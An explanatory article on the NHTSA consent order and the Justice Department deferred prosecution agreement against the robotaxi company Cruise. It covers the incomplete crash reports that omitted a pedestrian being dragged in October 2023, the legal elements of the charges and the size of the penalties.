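# Federal penalties on Cruise: the NHTSA fine and the Justice Department's deferred prosecution agreement

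## The crash, the duty to report it and the three reports

Cruise was a San Francisco company that ran robotaxis, cars for hire with no human driver. On October 2, 2023, one of its cars ran over a pedestrian, stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator of vehicle safety, but left the dragging out of its first two written reports. Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 26, 2024, a binding settlement without a trial. In November 2024 it admitted a criminal charge of filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024). Prosecutors settled that case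 through a deferred prosecution agreement, under which they filed the charge but agreed not to pursue it if the company met set conditions for three years.

Both penalties were for what Cruise told NHTSA in writing about the crash, not for the crash itself, so the cases depend on what the company knew when it filed each report.

Cruise started in 2013. General Motors (GM) bought it in 2016 and owned about 79 percent of it at the time of the crash. Cruise began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022.

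### The crash

The fullest account of the crash and its aftermath is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission in January 2024. A technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise also hired, is attached to the report.

At about 9:29 p.m., a Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan pulled away side by side from a green light at Fifth and Market Streets. A woman was crossing the far side of the intersection against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour without braking. It carried her on its hood and roof for 1.7 seconds and threw her into the Cruise car's path, and the Nissan's driver fled.

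The Cruise car struck her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. It had started braking only a quarter of a second before hitting her and was still moving at 18.6 miles per hour. Its left front wheel ran over her. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided this impact either.

The rest of the sequence came from the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drives the car without a human driver. The software determined where the car had been hit from the last tracked position of the object it had struck. The car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only the woman's raised leg, and the tracking data did not match her actual position. The software therefore classified a frontal collision as a side collision. Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over to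 the outermost lane after a side collision. The car was already in that lane, but its digital map mislabeled the lane's edge, which kept the software from accepting the spot as a place to stop.

The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then began a pullover maneuver with the woman underneath. It reached 7.7 miles per hour and covered about 20 feet. It stopped because the left rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault, and it came to rest 8.8 seconds after hitting her. In Exponent's view, an alert human driver would have realized that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

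The omission mattered because a regulator looking for defects in automated driving could learn much more from a car that drove off with a person beneath it than from an impact that almost nobody could have avoided.

### The Standing General Order

NHTSA collects crash reports on automated vehicles under its Standing General Order, first issued in June 2021. NHTSA says that before then, its sources of timely crash notices were limited and varied by manufacturer. The *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) was in force at the time of the crash. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) replaced it on June 16, 2025.

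The 2023 version bound every manufacturer and operator on an attached list, and Cruise's entry named its chief legal officer, Jeff Bleich, as the recipient. A listed company had to report a crash on a public road if the ADS was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. If someone died or went to a hospital, or if the crash involved a pedestrian or another person outside a car, the company had to send NHTSA a report within one calendar day of learning of the crash (the one-day report) and an updated version on the tenth day (the ten-day report). After that, whenever it learned something materially new, it had to send another update by the 15th of the following month. The order did not provide for a 30-day report, although Quinn Emanuel uses that name for the update Cruise filed on November 3.

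NHTSA required companies to report whatever information they had after one day and supply the rest later. Each update had to include all the required information, without referring back to an earlier report. NHTSA told any company that found an error in a report to contact the agency as soon as possible and identify the correction in its next report.

The report was an online form with a narrative field, where NHTSA asked for a written description of the "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Those words became central to both cases.

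### What the Quinn Emanuel report can establish

Cruise brought in the law firm Quinn Emanuel to represent it and GM jointly on October 25, 2023, the day after California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It interviewed no regulators, so its account of each briefing relies on Cruise's side. Some people Cruise had laid off in December declined to talk or did not answer, and the firm could not interview four of the contractors who had been at the scene. It was still reviewing documents when it delivered the report and left open the possibility of changing it.

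The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith added in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that Cruise had heavily redacted Exponent's analysis before publication.

These weaknesses affect questions of motive more than the sequence of events. Much of the timeline comes from messages and notes that employees wrote on the day, before anyone had opened an investigation, and a good deal of it embarrasses the firm's clients. Cruise accepted the firm's conclusions when it released the report. NHTSA, whose staff were on the October 3 call, gives the same sequence in the consent order, with the video first and then a one-day report that omitted the dragging. Prosecutors also describe a call on which the crucial part of the video did not play, though their account is not wholly independent, since Cruise shared the results of its internal investigation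 with them.

### October 3, hour by hour

On the night of the crash, Cruise's staff had a 14-second clip that ended before the pullover maneuver. They were focused on early news stories that blamed the Cruise car and did not mention the Nissan, which executives wanted corrected. But evidence of the dragging was already coming in. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood on the street, and his pictures were in the company's incident database by 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened the database from 5:11 a.m. onward, though its logs do not show who looked at the photographs.

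A much better record, the full video, was ready at 2:14 a.m. It is a 45-second recording from nine cameras that shows the impact, the pullover maneuver and the dragging. Nobody at Cruise knew it was there, because the company's system alerted staff only at 6:28 a.m., after it had processed all the other data from the car.

At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, posted in the emergency chat channel that the car appeared to have moved after the collision, based on data it had sent to Cruise's remote assistance center. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car while it moved. "I believe so," Wood replied. The channel had 77 employees in it at the time. The crisis management team discussed the movement at a 6:00 a.m. meeting, and at 6:25 the chief operating officer told six other senior leaders, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt. The senior leadership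 team discussed it at a 6:45 meeting. The two meetings had a total of 109 individual attendees, plus staff in five conference rooms. Quinn Emanuel concluded that more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before Cruise briefed any government body that day.

At 7:25 a.m. Cruise emailed NHTSA to offer a briefing and to say that a one-day report would follow. Before the briefing, NHTSA replied with questions about how the car had moved both before the incident and "following impact", and whether the ADS or a remote operator could tell that a pedestrian was trapped. It also asked for video.

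Six Cruise employees met at 9:05 a.m. to prepare. According to one attendee's notes, Alicia Fenrick, a deputy general counsel, called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly" and said Cruise would need to explain it. The group expected NHTSA to ask why the car had stopped and then gone forward, and drafted an answer. It chose to play the full video instead of the 14-second clip because it did not want to "be accused of hiding the ball". It planned to show the video and then wait for questions.

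The call with six NHTSA officials ran from 10:30 to 11:00 a.m. Wood, working from home on a poor connection, tried two or three times to play the video, but it kept freezing or going blank. At least two participants recalled that he once paused it just after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. He gave a general overview of the crash, but neither he nor his colleagues mentioned the pullover maneuver.

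One exchange may have made things worse. As participants discussed how first responders had freed the woman, someone said that a car should never move while a person is trapped beneath it, and nobody from Cruise added that its car had done so. Participants disagree about whether Wood or an NHTSA official said it first.

Cruise's team noticed the gap in the video right away. Andrew Rubenstein, a Cruise lawyer who had been on the call, wrote to a colleague that the video had cut out "before the vehicle started moving again after initial brake". He expected questions once NHTSA had the complete recording. In the team's talking points, someone marked the question about the car's movement after impact as "[Not discussed]".

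Just after noon, Cruise's engineers showed a chart of the car's movements to the crisis team and then to senior leadership, and explained that the car had dragged the pedestrian. At 1:40 p.m., Cruise sent NHTSA the full video through an upload link the agency had supplied as the morning call ended. At 2:37 p.m., Cruise filed the one-day report, but the narrative did not mention the pullover maneuver or the dragging.

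An hour later, Wood played the same video to San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, this time without a glitch. They saw the car move and asked whether the woman was underneath it, and Cruise's staff confirmed that she was.

### Who wrote the first two reports

Cruise had made a paralegal mainly responsible for these reports, and the paralegal also decided whether an accident had to be reported. The employee who had set up the company's system for reporting to NHTSA was on vacation. At 11:30 a.m. on October 3 the paralegal sent a draft of the one-day report to Rubenstein, Fenrick and Erik Moser, the communications director. Company policy required Fenrick and Moser to approve it.

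The draft came back with small changes. The final version described the Nissan as "deflecting" the pedestrian in front of the Cruise car instead of "launching" her. It added that she had first passed "completely" through the Cruise car's lane, and it removed a line saying that the crash had not damaged the car. According to Quinn Emanuel, nobody discussed whether to include the pullover maneuver. The paralegal told the firm's lawyers that he did not know about the maneuver when he filed the report.

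At least some of the people who received the draft knew about the dragging. Fenrick had identified the second movement as the main problem at the preparatory meeting that morning, and Rubenstein had written about it after the call. Only the person writing the narrative said he knew nothing of the dragging, and the lawyers who could have corrected him let the text go through without it. Some Cruise employees later argued that the form did not call for such detail.

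The ten-day report got even less attention. Cruise let the paralegal decide alone whether to add anything, and he needed approval only if he thought there was something to add. He sent three colleagues a chat message asking whether there were any updates to the incident, and in particular any news of the pedestrian's condition. An employee who dealt with the police answered, "Unfortunately no." That employee later said he had meant only her medical condition, but the paralegal took the answer to cover both questions. He checked the incident database, saw no updates and filed the report. In it, Cruise told NHTSA that there were "no updates related to this incident" and repeated the old narrative. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that any lawyer had looked at the report.

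Quinn Emanuel dates the ten-day report to October 10, but the consent order dates it to October 11. The difference matters little, because NHTSA objected to what the report omitted and did not allege that Cruise had filed it late.

The dragging was already public by either date. *Forbes* had reported it on October 6, citing a San Francisco politician, after Cruise decided not to answer the magazine's questions.

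### The November 3 update

NHTSA had meanwhile watched the full video. On an October 13 call, one of its officials told Cruise that the agency had learned of the dragging only from the video, according to employees who were on the call. Three days later NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians and cited Cruise's report of the October 2 crash among its evidence, but Cruise still did not correct the report.

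The correction came after GM stepped in. Bleich, the chief legal officer, had not reviewed either of the first two reports. After speaking with GM, he asked a colleague for a copy of the one-day report and whether any later report mentioned the second movement. None did, and the colleague told him the team had not discussed adding it. The next monthly update was due on November 15. Bleich wanted it sooner and wrote on November 1 that the priority was to be "complete and accurate" with regulators. Rubenstein thought the addition was unnecessary because Cruise was about to describe the movement in a recall notice for its driving software. GM pressed again, and Bleich had the text changed.

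Cruise filed the recall notice on November 2 and the updated crash report on November 3. In the crash report, Cruise added that the car had tried to pull over out of traffic, "pulling the individual forward, rather than remaining stationary", but did not give the distance. This was the first of Cruise's reports under the Standing General Order to describe what the car did after its first stop, and it came a month and a day after the crash.

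The public record does not show how GM came to see the problem or who at GM raised it. Smith observed that Quinn Emanuel quoted Cruise's internal messages at length but gave no names, quotations or citations for its dealings with GM, the firm's other client.

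## The civil case: what made the reports incomplete

In the consent order, NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed the one-day and ten-day reports but "omitted that material information from the reports". By that standard, a report was incomplete if its written narrative left out information that NHTSA required and the company had when it filed.

The reporting form required post-crash details, but NHTSA let companies add later any they had not learned in time. Whether a report was complete therefore depended on what the company knew when it filed. If Cruise had discovered the dragging on the fifth day, its one-day report would have been complete without it, and only the ten-day report would have had to mention it. But more than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging before the company filed the first report.

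Cruise's reason for leaving information out of its reports did not affect whether it had violated NHTSA's Standing General Order. NHTSA warned in the order that companies could face civil penalties if they failed to respond "timely, fully, or truthfully", so a company could violate it by leaving something out, even if it filed on time and wrote nothing false. NHTSA could have brought the same civil case even if it accepted Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, in the report that Cruise (2024) made public, that the evidence did not establish that any employee had meant to mislead regulators.

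The case depended on treating the company as knowing what its employees knew. The paralegal who filed the reports said he did not know about the dragging when he filed the first one, and NHTSA did not explain in the consent order whose knowledge it counted. But the duty to report fell on the company, and NHTSA defined "notice" of a crash as information received "from any internal or external source and in any form". That definition determines when the reporting deadline starts, not what the narrative must include, but it would be odd if Cruise could learn of a crash through its engineers and not learn from them what the car had done.

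### Cruise's reasons for the omission

Cruise did not set out a defense in the consent order. Quinn Emanuel quoted the company's fullest explanation, a draft answer for a company-wide meeting on October 30, 2023. An employee had asked why the written report left out the pullover maneuver, and said the omission looked like "an intentional decision, not an accidental oversight". Rubenstein, one of the lawyers who had received the draft of the one-day report, wrote the answer, and Fenrick, the deputy general counsel, approved it. Bleich, the chief legal officer, did not use it at the meeting and asked staff to wait for Quinn Emanuel's findings.

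Rubenstein wrote that the requirement was meant only "to notify the agency of the occurrence of crashes", and that Cruise had done that in line with its "usual practice". Another employee gave Bleich the same explanation when he asked about the reports.

This argument has some merit. A one-day deadline suits an alert better than a full account, and NHTSA wrote that it wanted the reports so that it could "identify crashes warranting further follow-up". But it also wrote that companies had to give it "sufficient information" to do so, and a bare notice would not show which crashes deserved a closer look. NHTSA listed software's decisions about how a vehicle should respond among the possible safety problems with automated driving, and the pullover maneuver was one of those decisions. Cruise had not treated the narrative as a bare notice either, since its staff had fine-tuned the account of the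 Nissan's part in the crash before filing.

Cruise had to report that its car dragged the woman, whether the dragging was part of the crash or came after it, because NHTSA asked for post-crash details too. Some employees told Quinn Emanuel that the narrative was supposed to cover only the collision, not what the car did afterwards. They could have pointed to NHTSA's definition of a crash, which is a physical impact that causes damage, injury or death. But even if the crash ended when the car first stopped, the dragging was still a post-crash detail.

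The employee who had set up Cruise's reporting system thought the dragging belonged in the report. Quinn Emanuel agreed after reading the requirements and found Rubenstein's explanation "difficult to square" with the wording of the form.

Cruise's best argument was that NHTSA already had the full video. NHTSA confirms in the consent order that Cruise sent the video, including post-crash footage, before filing the one-day report. The employee who answered Bleich's questions said that Cruise had submitted the video under NHTSA's Standing General Order authority, which would make it part of Cruise's formal response to the order.

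Uploading the video did not complete the report, though it makes it harder to believe that Cruise was hiding the dragging from NHTSA. NHTSA asked for a "written description". It also barred companies from filling gaps in an updated report by referring to an earlier one, so a company could hardly fill them with a video it had sent separately. NHTSA intended to publish what companies entered on the form, apart from a few items they could claim as confidential, so a member of the public reading Cruise's narrative would not have had the video. Quinn Emanuel also concluded that sharing a video did not excuse Cruise from telling regulators the material facts.

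Rubenstein's draft also misstated the events of October 3. He wrote that Cruise had shown NHTSA the full video that morning, although he had told a colleague the same day that it cut out before the car moved again. He also placed the upload after the report, when it had come almost an hour before. This mistake weakened Cruise's argument.

Probably none of these arguments explains why the dragging was initially left out. Nobody had discussed whether to include it in the one-day report, and a paralegal did not know about it, so he cannot have omitted it because he thought the form did not call for it. The arguments look more like justifications that Cruise's staff worked out later.

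### What Cruise conceded

In the consent order, NHTSA stated as fact that the dragging occurred, that the first two narratives omitted it, and that it first appeared in the November 3 update. NHTSA only "asserted" that the two reports violated the Standing General Order and that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed them. Cruise "represented" that it had reviewed its other crash reports in good faith.

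The order Cruise agreed to states the omission as fact and the violation as NHTSA's allegation, which Cruise neither admitted nor denied. NHTSA had obtained an admission from Cruise's parent company, GM, in a 2014 consent order over GM's late recall of cars with faulty ignition switches. As NHTSA put it, GM "admits that it violated the Safety Act". The Cruise order does not explain why NHTSA settled without an admission.

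The distinction mostly disappeared when NHTSA announced the settlement on September 30, 2024. The agency said that Cruise had failed to fully report the crash, according to Chapman's *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash* (2024). Cruise's chief safety officer, Steve Kenner, called the agreement "a step forward in a new chapter for Cruise" and promised "greater transparency with our regulators", according to TTNews' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He did not say that the company had broken any rule. Cruise had come closer to saying so in January, when it published a summary of Quinn Emanuel's findings that included "a fundamental misunderstanding of regulatory requirements and expectations".

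It also came close in what it told NHTSA about four other crash reports. Cruise had reviewed all its past reports and amended these four to describe more fully what the ADS had done. It said the crashes happened at low speed and caused no deaths or severe injuries. But it called the added details "necessary" and said it had included them to make the descriptions complete, which implies that the original reports were incomplete. NHTSA's announcement referred to "several incomplete reports" in addition to the two about the October 2 crash.

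At least one of the four reports that Cruise amended concerned a crash that NHTSA was studying for a possible defect. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), a closing summary from its Office of Defects Investigation, the agency had been examining whether Cruise's cars braked too hard without good reason, and it determined that the cars had contributed to ten crashes. The summary's list includes a crash from one of the four amended reports. NHTSA closed the investigation in August 2024, after Cruise recalled the software.

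The amendments suggest that Cruise's problems with report narratives were not limited to one chaotic day, which fits Rubenstein's remark about its usual practice. The extent of the problems is hard to judge because Cruise did the review itself and the consent order does not give the number of reports the company checked.

### The terms

NHTSA's officials signed the order on September 26, 2024. Within 30 days, Cruise had to pay the $1.5 million and meet NHTSA to settle the practical details. Within 60 days, it had to submit a corrective action plan for improving its crash-reporting procedures, training and practices. NHTSA wanted the plan to promote "objective reporting", meaning that Cruise should present the facts in a way that described the ADS's role. If NHTSA sent written comments, Cruise had 30 days to revise the plan.

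Cruise also had to report to NHTSA every 90 days on four subjects:

- its operations, including the number of cars, the miles they drove and whether they had a safety driver, for each zip code (the first of these reports was due within 60 days);
- material updates to its ADS software that it expected to affect driving;
- traffic violations by its cars while the ADS was engaged, whether or not they led to a citation;
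- the benchmarks it used to decide whether its operations were safe enough to continue or expand, or whether it should cut them back.

Most of this was unrelated to how Cruise wrote crash reports. NHTSA used a case about two missing descriptions to get regular information about the company's driving and how it judged its own safety. This was useful because Cruise was returning to the road. TTNews reported that it had recently resumed development work on public roads in California and was testing cars with safety drivers in Texas and Arizona. Cruise chose its own benchmarks, since NHTSA did not set a safety standard for it, but the company and the agency had to agree on which measurements it would report.

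Cruise also had to meet with NHTSA every 90 days to discuss its progress. NHTSA could shorten the interval for both the reports and the meetings to 60 days. Cruise stated that GM representatives would attend the meetings and that GM had committed to using "reasonable best efforts" to support Cruise's compliance. The order bound Cruise's parent companies and successors, and Cruise gave up any defense based on a change in its corporate structure.

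The order had a base term of two years. NHTSA could extend some or all of its provisions by up to one year if it reasonably found an extension warranted, but it had to give Cruise written notice and its factual reasons at least 30 days before the base term ended. Cruise had to submit a final report 90 days before that date and hold a closing meeting at least 60 days before it. If Cruise breached the order, NHTSA could go to any federal district court, where the company could argue only that it had paid the penalty or had substantially complied.

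### What the order released and what it left open

In return, NHTSA agreed to release Cruise and its current and former directors, officers and employees from civil penalties over crash reports. The release covered every report Cruise had filed under the Standing General Order up to the date the consent order took effect, including any with faults that nobody had yet found.

But Cruise would get the release only after it had paid and the order, including any extension, had expired, which would be late September 2026 at the earliest. Under GM's 2014 order, by contrast, NHTSA released GM from the settled penalties as soon as GM paid them.

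The release did not cover the safety of the cars themselves. NHTSA stated that the order did not affect any current or future investigation of Cruise's vehicles, and named the one it had opened in October 2023 into how they behaved around pedestrians. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency found five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. It closed the investigation on January 14, 2025, because Cruise had recalled the software that caused the pullover maneuver and had since stopped operating.

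The order did not protect Cruise from prosecution. It preserved every liability to the United States or any other governmental entity except the civil penalties NHTSA had agreed to release. That included criminal liability, though the order did not use the word "criminal". GM's 2014 order with NHTSA had expressly left open any "civil or criminal liabilities".

Insurance Journal (2024) reported in August, a month before Cruise's settlement with NHTSA, that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating the company over the crash. In November the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced a criminal charge, alleging that Cruise had given NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. NHTSA had not needed that allegation for its civil case.

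## The criminal case: a false record and the intent behind it

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced the criminal case on November 14, 2024, seven weeks after NHTSA signed the consent order. The FBI and the Department of Transportation's inspector general had investigated the case. Prosecutors charged Cruise in a criminal information, a formal charge filed without a grand jury indictment.

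The Justice Department charged Cruise under section 1519 of Title 18, the main federal criminal code, with giving NHTSA a false record. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2024 Year-End Update* (2025), a law firm's survey of the year's corporate criminal settlements, lists the case (No. 3:24-cr-00572) under that section.

Unlike NHTSA's civil case, the criminal charge alleged an intent to interfere with the agency's investigation. Prosecutors did not say in their announcement who at Cruise had that intent.

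### The elements of the offense

At trial, prosecutors would have had to prove each element of the offense beyond a reasonable doubt. The Ninth Circuit's *19.4 Obstruction of Justice*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California, requires that the defendant knowingly altered, destroyed, concealed or falsified a record, document or object. The defendant must also have intended to impede, obstruct or influence "an actual or contemplated investigation" of a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. *Destruction or Alteration of Evidence in Federal Investigation* (2022), from the reference work Modern Federal Jury Instructions, divides the offense into five elements, including "active conduct" by the defendant.

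That requirement matters because Cruise's staff created no record when they failed to mention the dragging on the October 3 call, so their silence alone would not obviously fall under section 1519. However, Cruise wrote and filed a narrative that afternoon.

The omission could make the narrative false because NHTSA's form required "post-crash details". A reader would expect the narrative to cover anything important the car did after the impact, and if it mentioned no further movement, would conclude that there had been none. The account could therefore be false even if every sentence in it was true. Prosecutors said the omission made the one-day report "inaccurate and incomplete in light of NHTSA's requirements", and did not point to any untrue sentence in it.

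Cruise made a more direct misstatement to the press. Well into the afternoon of October 3, its communications staff told reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". Senior members of the team already knew that it had moved again, according to the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise published. The criminal charge, however, concerned a record given to a federal agency, not the statement to reporters.

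Prosecutors have also treated omissions from ships' logs as false records. In a 2024 case that Gibson Dunn lists, the ship manager Gremex agreed to plead guilty to giving the Coast Guard false records that concealed an illegal discharge of oily water. The government alleged that the company had not adequately documented its discharges in the ship's oil record book.

In its ten-day report, Cruise wrote that there had been no updates since its first submission. This was literally true of the dragging, because the company had known about it before filing the first report. But Cruise was also telling NHTSA that its original account still stood. Prosecutors described the ten-day report as a failure to correct the first one, not as a separate offense.

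NHTSA clearly had jurisdiction, since it is part of the Department of Transportation and regulates vehicle safety. It is less clear that there was an investigation to obstruct when Cruise filed its reports. NHTSA told Cruise on October 12 that it planned to open one and did so on October 16, after Cruise had submitted both reports. The words "actual or contemplated" cover an investigation that has not yet opened. Cruise's staff also had reason to expect scrutiny, since they had prepared for questions about the car's second movement.

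### Whether anyone meant to mislead NHTSA

Courthouse News reported the admission under the headline *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*, but Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead.

The best evidence in Cruise's favor is still that it sent NHTSA the full video before filing the one-day report. The U.S. Attorney's Office acknowledged in its announcement that Cruise had sent the video "the same day", but did not say which came first.

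Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent, however, was mostly about meetings. The firm's instructions, set out in the report Cruise released, included finding out whether Cruise had played the full video for NHTSA or told the agency about the dragging, but did not specifically mention the written crash reports. The firm based its finding on Cruise's attempts to play the video, its upload of the video to NHTSA, its offer to show the video to California's utilities commission, and its open discussion with San Francisco officials. That evidence helps explain the briefings more than why lawyers who knew about the dragging let the crash report narrative be submitted without mentioning it.

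Quinn Emanuel also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved that California's motor vehicle department had not noticed the dragging at its own briefing. The firm reasoned that this relief did not prove an earlier intent to deceive. It also reported that senior leaders had decided not to tell the press about the dragging. One employee wrote that they were leaning toward not sharing it "unless we're backed into a corner".

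Cruise also had a possible motive. At a meeting that began at 12:40 p.m. on October 3, engineers and safety staff asked whether the company should ground its cars until it could improve their ability to detect people underneath or very close to them. Vogt, the chief executive, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding them. When Cruise filed the one-day report two hours later, it therefore had a reason to want NHTSA not to focus on the pullover maneuver. No evidence links the decision to keep the cars running to the wording of the report, and sending the video made NHTSA more likely to notice the maneuver.

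Prosecutors credited Cruise with "conducting a thorough internal investigation" and making its findings public, but they charged the company with an intent that the investigation, conducted by Quinn Emanuel, had not established.

Prosecutors may have had evidence that Quinn Emanuel had not seen, or they may have interpreted the same evidence differently. They had access to more than the firm had published, because it reported before finishing its review and Cruise cooperated with the government. Cruise shared some privileged documents, made witnesses available for interviews and provided information that prosecutors said they could not otherwise have obtained. But the prosecutors' announcement contains no new evidence of what any employee wanted NHTSA to believe.

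Another possible explanation is that the word "influence" is broad. Prosecutors did not have to show that Cruise had tried to stop the investigation or keep the dragging secret forever, and the headline of their announcement used only the verb "influence". An employee who wanted NHTSA to concentrate on the Nissan could have meant to influence the investigation even while a colleague was sending the video. This is plausible because Cruise's leaders were preoccupied that day with showing that the Nissan had caused the crash. But the explanation still requires someone to have had that aim when Cruise filed the report, and Quinn Emanuel found that nobody had discussed whether to include the dragging.

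A company can form an intent only through its people. US law generally holds a corporation criminally responsible for what its employees do in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. The same prosecutors' office had earlier settled with Uber over hiding a 2016 data breach from the Federal Trade Commission. Uber accepted responsibility for the acts of its "officers, directors, employees, and agents", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Uber Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement Related to 2016 Data Breach*.

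Cruise could have known about the dragging because its employees' knowledge can be attributed to the company, but it is harder to combine several people's states of mind into a single intent. If the paralegal did not know and the lawyers did not think about the omission, Cruise was careless, but nobody meant to influence NHTSA. The company had that intent only if at least one person who knew about the dragging deliberately let the report mislead NHTSA.

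Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for ensuring that "employees identified as responsible for the conduct at issue" no longer worked there. Cory LeGars, who led the inspector general's western office, said the agreement held Cruise and its employees accountable for "their lack of candor". These statements support the idea that the company was answering for its staff, but prosecutors did not say in the announcement which employees they meant or what those employees had intended.

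Cruise also had strong reasons to settle, whether or not prosecutors could have proved intent. A trial would have kept the dragging in the news while the company was trying to win back regulators' trust, and the agreement offered a way to avoid a conviction. By January 2024, eleven employees involved directly or indirectly in the briefings had left, so the new managers could accept responsibility without accusing themselves. This explanation is an inference from Cruise's situation, since neither the company's public statement nor the prosecutors' announcement explains why Cruise settled.

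The admission would make sense even if prosecutors never found a message in which someone proposed hiding the dragging. Cruise still conceded more than it had to NHTSA. It neither admitted nor denied the violation in the consent order, but in the criminal case it accepted responsibility for the whole charge, including the intent. It did so in a negotiated settlement, so prosecutors never had to prove that intent at trial.

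### The deferred prosecution agreement

If a company complies with a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors normally ask the court to dismiss the charge at the end. The U.S. Department of Justice promised to do this in a three-year agreement with Toyota over wire fraud, and Toyota admitted to a detailed statement of facts. Uber's non-prosecution agreement was milder, because prosecutors typically file no charge under such agreements. A guilty plea would have been harsher than either agreement, because it leads to a conviction.

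Cruise's agreement also had a three-year term. The company had to:

- pay a $500,000 criminal fine;
- cooperate with government investigations;
- put a safety compliance program in place;
- report to the U.S. Attorney's Office every year on that program and its other corrective measures.

Gibson Dunn adds that Cruise agreed to review and audit measures. Lee (2024) reports in *Cruise pays fine, avoids criminal case for automated vehicle accident* that the company had paid the fine by November 26. If Cruise did not meet all its obligations, prosecutors could pursue the original charge. The company would probably have had a weak defense because it had already admitted responsibility.

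The U.S. Attorney's Office did not mention an independent monitor for Cruise, and Gibson Dunn describes the annual reports as self-reports. GM had faced closer supervision under its own deferred prosecution agreement. In that case, GM admitted failing to disclose a deadly safety defect to consumers and its regulator, and had to accept an independent monitor of its safety reporting and public statements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*.

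### Why prosecutors were lenient

Prosecutors cited the nature and seriousness of the offense, Cruise's cooperation and the changes it had made. Cruise had shared documents, made witnesses available, given factual presentations and pointed out issues likely to interest the government.

Some of this cooperation was not entirely voluntary. Cruise told the government about its internal investigation and offered to help only after learning that the government had opened its own. On January 12, 2024, a judge at California's utilities commission ordered Cruise to attach the Quinn Emanuel report to a settlement motion due by January 30. Cruise released the report a few days before that deadline.

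Coming forward earlier might have earned Cruise a better deal. Gibson Dunn counted 99 corporate criminal settlements in 2024, and prosecutors expressly credited a company with promptly reporting its own misconduct in only two of them. In both, they declined to bring charges and the companies gave up money instead. Cruise still did better than most companies in the survey, since 75 of the settlements were guilty pleas and only 14 were deferred prosecution agreements like Cruise's.

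Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects to such leniency and argues that the Justice Department should normally offer a company accused of a crime only a negotiated plea or a public trial. In Cruise's case, a trial might have clarified whether anyone meant to influence NHTSA's investigation, but the company could also have won.

Much of the credit Cruise received for corrective measures was for leadership departures. Claims Journal (2024) reported that its chief executive and its co-founder both resigned, and the company had removed much of its senior leadership in December 2023. Gibson Dunn also notes that Cruise had revamped its safety and incident response procedures. The earlier procedures had failed on the night of the crash. According to at least one employee, staff abandoned the incident response playbook that night because it was "too manually intensive".

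The U.S. Attorney's Office did not announce charges against any individual. LeGars warned that investigators would pursue "companies and individuals" who intentionally got around federal regulations, but the only consequence for employees that prosecutors mentioned was losing their jobs. By contrast, when the Justice Department announced a deferred prosecution agreement with the cryptocurrency company BIT Mining over foreign bribery four days later, it also announced an indictment of the company's former chief executive.

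Cruise's president, Craig Glidden, responded that the company would comply with the agreement "under new leadership and with a firm commitment to transparency with our regulators". He did not say in the statement whether anyone at Cruise had meant to mislead NHTSA. In January, he had signed the filing that disclosed Quinn Emanuel's findings on that question.

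## The size of the penalties and what became of their terms

Cruise's two federal penalties totaled $2 million, which looks small for a company of its size. The criminal fine could not legally have been much larger, and the civil penalty was close to what NHTSA's daily maximum would produce for two reports left uncorrected for a few weeks.

### The legal ceilings

Under the Safety Act, each day a company fails to do something NHTSA requires counts as a separate violation. When Cruise filed its reports, NHTSA could seek up to $26,315 per violation per day and up to $131,564,183 for a related series of violations, according to the Department of Transportation's *Revisions to Civil Penalty Amounts, 2024* (2023). The department raised both figures on December 28, 2023, but only for later violations.

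NHTSA gave no formula for the $1.5 million in the consent order, so any calculation is only an illustration. If each deficient report counted as a new violation every day until the November 3 update, the one-day report would account for 31 violations and the ten-day report, by NHTSA's dating, for 23. At $26,315 each, those 54 violations would total $1,421,010, about $79,000 less than Cruise paid.

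The match may be a coincidence. If NHTSA had treated the two reports as one continuing failure, the maximum would have been 31 days of penalties, or $815,765. If it had also counted the four other reports that Cruise later amended, the maximum would have been higher, depending on how long each had gone uncorrected. The penalty was about 1 percent of the cap for a series of violations, but a company would reach that cap only after about 5,000 daily violations.

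A separate provision covers false or misleading reports, with much lower limits of $6,441 per violation and $1,288,315 for a series of violations. Cruise paid more than either limit. NHTSA could seek the larger penalty for incomplete reports because it relied on the general provision for disobeying its orders.

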